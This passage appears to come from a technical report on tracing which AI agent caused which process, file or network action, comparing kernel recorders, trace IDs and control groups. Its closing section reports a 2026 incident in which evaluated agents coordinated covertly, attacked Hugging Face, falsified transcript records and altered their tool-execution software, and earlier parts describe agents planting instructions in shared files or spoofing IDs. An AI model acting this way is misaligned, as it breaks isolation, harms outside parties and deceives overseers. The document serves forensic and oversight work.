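The real error rate could be lower or higher than the model's. An overflowing buffer tends to drop neighbouring events together, so the true process and its competitor may both be lost, leaving no link rather than a wrong one. Polling raises the error rate when the true process is short-lived and the others are long-lived. If the recorder misses the true process with probability *p* = 40% but never misses the others, the share of links that are wrong is *pm* / (1 − *p* + *pm*), which for *m* = 1 is 40% instead of the model's 29%.

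The value of *m* depends on the workload. An unusual command with a long list of arguments may have no competitors, while several agents testing the same repository could repeatedly run identical commands. A recorder that always picks the nearest match would do worse than in the model, because it can choose wrongly even when the record is complete.

An event missing from a kernel log can therefore cause false attribution, because matching the remaining records can link an action to the wrong agent. The inferred links don't show how many events were lost, so an analyst needs to know the recorder's loss rate before trusting them.

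### Labels that the kernel carries

AgentLoupe, Bao and colleagues' recorder, avoids matching after the event. It reads model traffic in the same way as AgentSight, but when an agent sends a new, independent prompt, it gives the sending thread a fresh number, called a chain ID. The number then spreads by a few rules:

- A child process inherits the number from its parent.
- When a process with a number writes to a file, AgentLoupe stores the number for that file.
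- A process that later opens or executes the file receives the number.
- A process that receives data through a socket receives the sender's number.

Every event record includes the current number, so an analyst can group events without comparing times or text.

The main test was Bao and colleagues' example of a script that an agent writes and the system's scheduler runs an hour later. AgentSight's rules exclude the job both because the scheduler doesn't descend from the agent and because the delay far exceeds 500 milliseconds. When the agent wrote the script, AgentLoupe stored the chain ID for it. The scheduler's process received that ID when it opened and ran the script, and the network connection that followed received it too.

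*Agent-Warden*'s marks also travel through files, but they show only that an agent was involved, while a chain ID also shows which prompt the activity came from.

A chain ID is still less specific than a tool-call identifier. In the scheduler test, five model interactions shared one ID, so it identified a chain of work rather than a single call. The ID also belongs to a thread. B and C could have different IDs if they ran on separate threads, but if one thread sent both prompts, C's ID would replace B's. Shell 501 could then inherit C's ID if process 400 created it after the change, and the link would be wrong even though the recorder had lost nothing.

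To keep labels from spreading too widely, AgentLoupe also does not replace a newer number with an older one, and it blocks numbers from another session. When it blocks a transfer, it records a connection between the two chains instead of merging them.

In a second test, an agent in one session wrote a harmful instruction into a file that agents read when they start. An independent session later loaded the file and followed the instruction. AgentLoupe kept the two sessions' chains separate but linked them through the file, so an analyst could trace the second session's behaviour to the first.

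Overhead averaged 4.5% for exploring a repository, 8.0% for writing code and 7.7% for compiling it, over five runs of each task. Switching off the spreading of labels reduced these figures to 1.7%, 3.1% and about zero, so spreading labels accounts for most of the overhead. AgentSight added 1.7% to 4.5% on the same tasks.

Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe makes false links or misses real ones. False links seem likely on a busy machine, because a process receives a file's label as soon as it opens the file, even if it reads nothing. An agent that once wrote to a shared log could pass its label to every program that later opens the log. Users can make labels expire or exclude particular paths, but a label that expires after a day couldn't link the agent to a job that runs a week later.

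Lost records do less harm here than they do to inferred links, because AgentLoupe updates the numbers inside the kernel whether or not the record reaches user space. If a record is lost on the way to storage, the analyst loses that event, but later events still have the right number.

### An identifier in the environment

The third method gives the process a join key when it starts, such as the span ID that Claude Code puts in `TRACEPARENT`. If a kernel recorder saves the environment at exec, an analyst can look up shell 501's span ID in the orchestrator's trace and find B's call, even though shell 502 ran the same command.

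OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* describes how programs should pass on such an ID. The specification is a release candidate, so it is close to final. It recommends giving each child process a separate copy of the environment. If process 400 instead wrote B's ID and then C's into its own environment before starting either shell, both shells would inherit C's ID.

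Programs normally read the variable once, at startup, so the method doesn't suit reused shells and workers.

The variable is also easy to copy or change. OpenTelemetry warns that other processes and users may be able to read it, and a command can set it to any value before running another program. An agent could label a script with another agent's ID to hide its own work. The value at the first exec of shell 501 is the most trustworthy, because the executor set it before any of B's command ran. For the shell's descendants, the kernel's parent links are better evidence than the variable.

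A span can also show whether the link worked. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes the `parent.source` attribute, which Claude Code adds to each turn's span. Its value is `env` if the span took its parent from the environment and `none` if it started a new trace. Suppose B starts `claude -p` from its shell and the new session's span contains `none`. An investigator would know to look for the parent in the kernel's record, instead of concluding that no other agent had started the session.

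### A control group for each agent

Control groups can also serve as a join key, because the kernel already tracks them. The orchestrator would create one group for B and another for C, record which group belongs to which agent, and have the executor start each agent's commands in the right group. A kernel recorder that logs the control group with each event would then identify the agent behind each event.

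Control group membership suits this purpose because every process belongs to exactly one group, and a new process starts in its parent's group (Heo, 2015, *Control Group v2*). A script that clears its environment loses `TRACEPARENT` but stays in B's group.

*AgentCgroup* (2026) describes a system that gives each tool call its own cgroup. A wrapper around Bash intercepts each command, creates a temporary cgroup named after a PID and a time, moves the command's process into it, and removes the cgroup when the command ends. The system is designed to limit each call's memory and processor use, not to record provenance, and the cgroup's name doesn't contain the tool-call identifier. The wrapper would also have to log that identifier before the cgroup could be used to join records from the two layers.

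Heo notes that moving a running process to another group doesn't move its existing children. If shell 501 has already started Python when the executor moves the shell, Python stays in the old group. A change to the Linux kernel's *clone3* call removes this gap by letting a program create a process directly in a chosen group. It also avoids a global lock that slows down moves. That delay would be a problem for an executor that runs many short commands.

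Control groups can separate the processes that agents B and C start, but they can't separate B from C inside process 400, because all of a process's threads normally belong to the same group.

An agent may also be able to change its own group. A Linux administrator can give an ordinary user control of part of the group hierarchy, and that user can then move processes within it. If B's commands run as the same user as the orchestrator, B could move a process into C's group. A patch on the linux-audit mailing list proposed a stricter identifier for containers. The orchestrator would set it before the process started its program, and children would inherit it. To prevent tampering, the kernel would let it be set only once for each process.

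### Where both keys stop

Both keys pass from parent to child, so they are lost when B asks an existing service to start a process, as commonly happens with containers. According to ADMIN Magazine's *Managing containers with Podman*, the `docker` command sends its instructions to a background service, which arranges for the container to start. The container's processes don't descend from B's shell, so they inherit neither its environment nor its control group. The Docker service runs as root, according to Walsh's *Podman*. In the kernel's record, the container appears to come from a system service that any authorised user could have called. AgentSight's ancestry rule would fail here too.

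Podman, a similar tool, creates containers as its own child processes, so the chain of parent processes leads back to B. ADMIN Magazine notes that the kernel's audit system can then link activity inside a container to the user who started the container.

| What happens | `TRACEPARENT` | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| The executor starts a new shell for each call | Identifies the call | Identifies the agent, or the call if each has its own group |
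| A script clears its environment | Lost | Kept |
| One worker serves B and then C | Keeps its first value | Wrong unless the executor moves the worker each time |
| B starts a container through Docker | Lost unless the command passes it on | Lost |
| A scheduler runs B's script later | Lost | Lost |

The last case needs labels on files, as in AgentLoupe. A deployment could use both methods, with a join key for the processes the executor starts and labels on the files those processes leave behind.

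A key also has to reach whoever keeps the other record. In 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face had evidence of the agent's actions, while OpenAI separately found unusual activity in its evaluation. The attack traffic contained no standard identifier that would have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, so the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. `TRACEPARENT` would not have solved this by itself, because an attacker can leave it out and the ID is useless to anyone without access to the trace.

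### What a lost event does to a join key

If both shells have separate IDs and the recorder loses the start of shell 502, a search for C's ID finds no shell. It doesn't return shell 501, which has B's ID. The analyst has a gap to investigate, whereas ExecWeave's rule could have produced a false link from the same loss. A join key can still produce a false link if a reused worker keeps an old value or an agent copies another agent's, but running more unrelated processes on the machine doesn't make either mistake more likely.

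Researchers could also use join keys to measure the missing error rates of the other methods. They could run several agents with keys switched on, withhold the keys from AgentSight, AgentLoupe or ExecWeave, and count how many of the resulting links match the keys. To test the effect of event loss, they could then delete a known share of the process records and repeat the matching. None of the three papers reports such a test on real agents, though Bao and colleagues call for experiments with known chains of events.

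## Which layers should a given deployment record at?

A join key is useless if one of the two layers wasn't recording, so an operator, meaning whoever runs the agents, has to choose the layers before anything goes wrong. The choice takes four steps:

1. *Write down the question the record must answer.* "Which agent damaged this file?" needs different records from "Why does the agent keep repeating this search?"
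2. *List the layers the operator controls.* A company that owns its servers can record in the host kernel, but one that rents a hosted model can't record inside the model runtime.
3. *Find the layer where each identity in the question first exists.* Record it there, along with a key that the next layer also stores.
4. *Add an independent layer where the first could be wrong or silent.* Two layers are independent if a single fault or attacker can't corrupt both.

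The third step leads to different layers for different questions:

| Question | Identity needed | Where it first exists |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent started C? | The parent agent instance | Orchestrator |
| Which tool call started shell 502? | The call and the PID | Tool executor |
| Which process changed this file? | The process and the file | Host kernel |
| For whom was the agent working? | The user | The service that accepted the user's request |
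| Whose message did the agent act on? | The message and both agents | The file or service that carried the message |

Finding the agent that damaged a file takes the first three layers together, joined by the PID and the tool-call ID.

The user's identity is easy to lose because it enters at login, and several programs must each pass it on before it reaches a tool call. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated and remain open to challenge afterwards.

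In the fourth step, a second log isn't always independent of the first. If the orchestrator and the executor both run in process 400, one crash can destroy the unsaved entries of both. A gateway on another machine or a recorder in the host kernel would survive that crash.

### When application traces are enough

For debugging, application traces are usually enough. A developer who wants to know why an agent repeated a search needs the prompts, the tool results and the order of events, and a trace has all of these in readable form. Anthropic says that Claude Code nests a sub-agent's spans under the parent's tool span, so a single trace shows the whole chain of delegation. The developer can turn on tracing without administrator rights, and can often run the task again if the trace is incomplete.

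An investigator rarely has that second chance. A trace also depends on the cooperation of the software that writes it, and even a long one can lack the fact the investigator needs. Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

Kernel evidence doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, provided that the agent can't tamper with the recorder. But it is weak at identifying which model request led to an event. Bao and colleagues point out that an ordinary system-level graph shows a whole agent session as one node, however many model requests it contained.

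The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face illustrates both points. Hugging Face said anomaly detection on its own infrastructure caught the intrusion, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, so detection didn't depend on the attacking agents' cooperation. But that evidence didn't identify the agents' owner. OpenAI didn't come forward until five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

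Application traces alone are reasonable where a wrong record would only waste a developer's time. The case for adding kernel evidence is strong if an agent can run commands on data that would be hard to restore, or if it reads web pages or emails from strangers, since hidden instructions in them can make a trusted agent act against its operator. The slowdown from kernel recording can be as low as a few percent, but the operator also has to test whether the recorder loses events under load.

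### Five deployments

| Deployment | Where to record | Join key | Remaining blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents inside one trusted service | Orchestrator and tool executor, with a gateway as a check | Agent and tool-call IDs, and the PID of each command | What a command did after it started |
| Coding agent on a laptop, without administrator rights | The agent's own telemetry, and strace on Linux | Span ID in `TRACEPARENT` | Programs that a background service starts, and tampering by the agent |
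| Many agents in containers on one host | Orchestrator and host kernel | Container ID and control group | Agents that share a container, and messages through shared services |
| Hosted model with provider-run tools | Orchestrator, provider's traces and the services the tools act on | Trace ID, and a separate credential for each agent | Processes on the provider's machines |
| Serverless functions | Inside the function's container, and in the platform's logs | Request ID and container ID | Anything that happens after an attacker takes over the container |

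In a trusted service, a kernel recorder adds little information about spawn edges, because the sub-agents don't run as separate processes. A gateway provides a better check on the orchestrator's trace, since each model request that reaches the gateway should match a `chat` span in the trace, apart from retries. If the gateway has logged 1,000 requests and the trace accounts for 950, the trace missed 50 requests. The operator should add a kernel recorder if the service also gives its sub-agents a shell and write access to valuable files.

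If the service starts Claude Code through Anthropic's Agent SDK, the SDK passes on the current trace context automatically, so Claude Code's spans join the service's trace.

On a laptop, the user should first confirm that telemetry arrives, because Claude Code doesn't show export errors by default. Anthropic suggests checking for the metric `claude_code.session.count` or starting Claude Code with `--debug-file`, which writes the exporter's errors to a file.

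A Linux user can normally also run the agent under strace without administrator rights. strace can print the environment of each new program, including `TRACEPARENT`. Running under strace slows the agent down and stops it from attaching a debugger to its own programs, because a process can have only one tracer. On Windows and macOS, the portable alternative is to check the process list at intervals, which misses many short-lived commands.

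Either way, the agent runs under the same user account as the recorder, so it could stop the recorder or edit a local log. Sending the telemetry to another machine protects the entries already sent.

When many containers share a host, the operator can place the recorder outside them, where even an agent that controls its own container can't switch it off. The kernel's parent links will often lead to the container service instead of an agent, so the orchestrator has to log which container it requested for which agent.

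Choosing the software is harder, because Houssel and colleagues rate seven of the eight provenance systems they surveyed as unmaintained. The exception, SPADE, lost nearly all events in their process test. They consider Tracee and Tetragon, two actively developed eBPF monitoring tools, better foundations. Both tools recognise containers and record events from the software that schedules them, but they produce event logs instead of provenance graphs. Houssel and colleagues also found considerable event loss when tools of this kind monitored many system calls. An operator could start by recording process creations and writes to a few protected directories, then add more only if the recorder keeps up.

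When a provider runs both the model and the tools, the local kernel can record little more than an encrypted connection. Suppose B asks a provider-run coding tool to change a file in an online repository. The orchestrator can record the request, the provider can record the process, and the repository service can record the change. If B and C use the same account, the service's log won't show which of them made the change. Giving each agent its own credential puts the agent's identity in a log that neither the agent nor the model provider controls, though an agent could still steal another's credential.

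The provider's part of the record depends on the contract. Before an incident, the operator should find out whether the provider stores the trace ID it receives, how long it keeps its logs and whether it will hand them over.

### Serverless functions

A serverless platform starts a container when a request arrives, runs the customer's function in it and may discard the container soon afterwards. The customer has no access to the host kernel. Datta, Polinsky and colleagues (2022), in *Alastor*, describe a recorder that works from inside the container:

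1. The platform's request handler receives a request, and Alastor links the request's ID to the process that runs the function.
2. strace records the system calls of that process and its descendants.
3. A proxy in the container reads the function's web traffic, including encrypted traffic.
4. Alastor matches each web request to the process that sent it by looking up which process used the network port.
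5. A central service regularly collects the resulting graphs and connects them using the platform's logs. A container that is shutting down sends whatever the service hasn't yet collected.

Datta and colleagues tested Alastor on an online shop made of 13 functions, with a vulnerability they had planted. The simulated attacker used one request to leave a script in a container and a second to run it, which was possible because platforms often reuse containers to save startup time. Epsagon, a commercial tracing tool, drew the same graph of function calls for the attack as for an ordinary purchase. Its other data showed an unusually long run and a reused container, but both have innocent explanations. Alastor's graph showed the first request writing the script and the second running it.

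This is good evidence for recording system calls as well as function calls, though it comes from a planted weakness in a demonstration application. The two tools also ran on different platforms, because Epsagon didn't support the one Alastor used.

The shop's functions took 13.74% longer to respond on average. A text-analysis function that made many system calls took twice as long, about 2.5 seconds instead of 1.2. Because serverless customers pay for running time, Datta and colleagues estimate that this function's monthly computing bill would rise from $66 to $131 at ten requests per second.

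Alastor needs the platform operator's cooperation, though not kernel access. Its central service runs alongside the platform's services, and Datta and colleagues changed the request handler of OpenFaaS, an open-source platform. Customers of a commercial platform might be able to run strace and the proxy in their own containers, but they would need the provider's logs to connect one function to the next.

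An attacker who fully controls a container could erase entries or stop new ones from leaving, though collecting the graphs more often would limit the loss. Alastor draws a file edge when a program opens a file, based on the access the program requested, so an edge doesn't prove that any data moved.

An ordinary purchase produced a graph of only 69 nodes and 80 edges. Datta and colleagues argue that dependency explosion doesn't arise, because each function does a small job and finishes. Xi, Wan and colleagues (2025) disagree, and *ERINYES* lists it among the problems of existing methods for investigating serverless attacks. For agents, whether it arises probably depends on how the operator divides the work. A function that handles one tool call should give a small graph, while one that stays open to serve several agents would mix their inputs like any other long-running process.

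The tests didn't include AI agents, but Alastor stores the headers of each request. If an orchestrator put B's `traceparent` in a header, an investigator could follow the function's system calls back to B.

### Privacy and storage

A spawn edge needs only the child, the parent, the tool call that triggered it and the time. At 300 bytes each, 10,000 edges take up 3 MB.

Model traffic takes up far more space, partly because an orchestrator usually sends the history again with each request. Suppose each turn adds 4 kB. After 100 turns the history is 400 kB long, but the requests add up to

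4 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 20,200 kB

or about 20 MB for one agent. A recorder that stored each message once and referred to it afterwards would avoid most of this.

Prompts can also contain customer data, private source code or a password that some tool printed. Claude Code lets an operator record spawn edges without recording prompt text. According to *Claude Code*, a guide by the monitoring vendor Last9, prompt text is not recorded by default, and the setting that turns on traces also adds the IDs of the agent and its parent.

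Recorders that read decrypted traffic collect the text whether or not it is needed to answer the question. AgentLoupe stores what it classifies as prompts, responses and tool calls, then passes each captured chain to another language model, which looks for signs of an attack. If an outside provider hosts that model, the operator has to trust another company with the same text.

A record that leaves out prompts can still contain sensitive data. Command lines and environment variables often contain passwords and access keys, so a kernel recorder that needs `TRACEPARENT` should save only that variable. Alastor stores request and response bodies, which in an online shop could include card numbers.

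Storage itself can be cheap. Datta and colleagues estimate that 30 million shop requests a month would produce about 6.6 GB of logs after filtering and compression, and that storing one month's logs at a time would cost $5.44 over three years. At the same rate, keeping every month's logs would cost about $100 over the three years. Agents' logs would probably compress less well, because their test repeated the same purchase thousands of times.

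An operator can reduce the privacy risk by, for example, keeping spawn edges for a year and deleting prompts after a month. Someone who discovers an attack six months after it happened could still see which agent started which, but probably not why.

### What investigators could learn from OpenAI's records

The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR is an independent group that evaluates AI models. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from two records:

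- the contents of the message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and reasoning of a single agent

A spawn tree of OpenAI's test would have shown no edges between the agents, because the test started each one separately. The investigators found the connections by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that led back to the same coordinating agent.

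How many messages the investigators could attribute depended on how OpenAI selected the transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen partly by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took 15 messages about the attack and could identify who wrote only three of them from this set, though a more thorough search by OpenAI later found six. OpenAI then added a larger set, selected by a simple search for the message board's location. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and found the exact tool call behind 93 and the likely author of another six.

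METR estimates that the final transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some records disappeared when containers reset to an earlier state, and some transcripts ended too early.

Matching by text probably worked this well because the messages were unusual and often included a name the sender had chosen. But an agent could have signed with another agent's name. If the board's entries had carried an identifier from OpenAI's own systems, most of the searching would have been unnecessary.

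The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by running the `date` command, and estimated the times in between. They checked the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. A timestamp on every tool call would have avoided this work.

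More seriously, agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". Agents also found ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran.

All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Neither of its main sources was an independent record of the processes that ran. A kernel recorder might have exposed the mismatch, but it would have had to run outside the machines the agents could control, because some agents had replaced part of the software that carried out their tool calls.

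METR thought it unlikely that agents had edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board, but couldn't rule it out. It also couldn't explain why many of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. Some agents had communicated through other channels, which the copy of the board didn't cover.

The volume of the records was another source of uncertainty. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. These agents made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't be sure that the model had reported honestly on the other agents.
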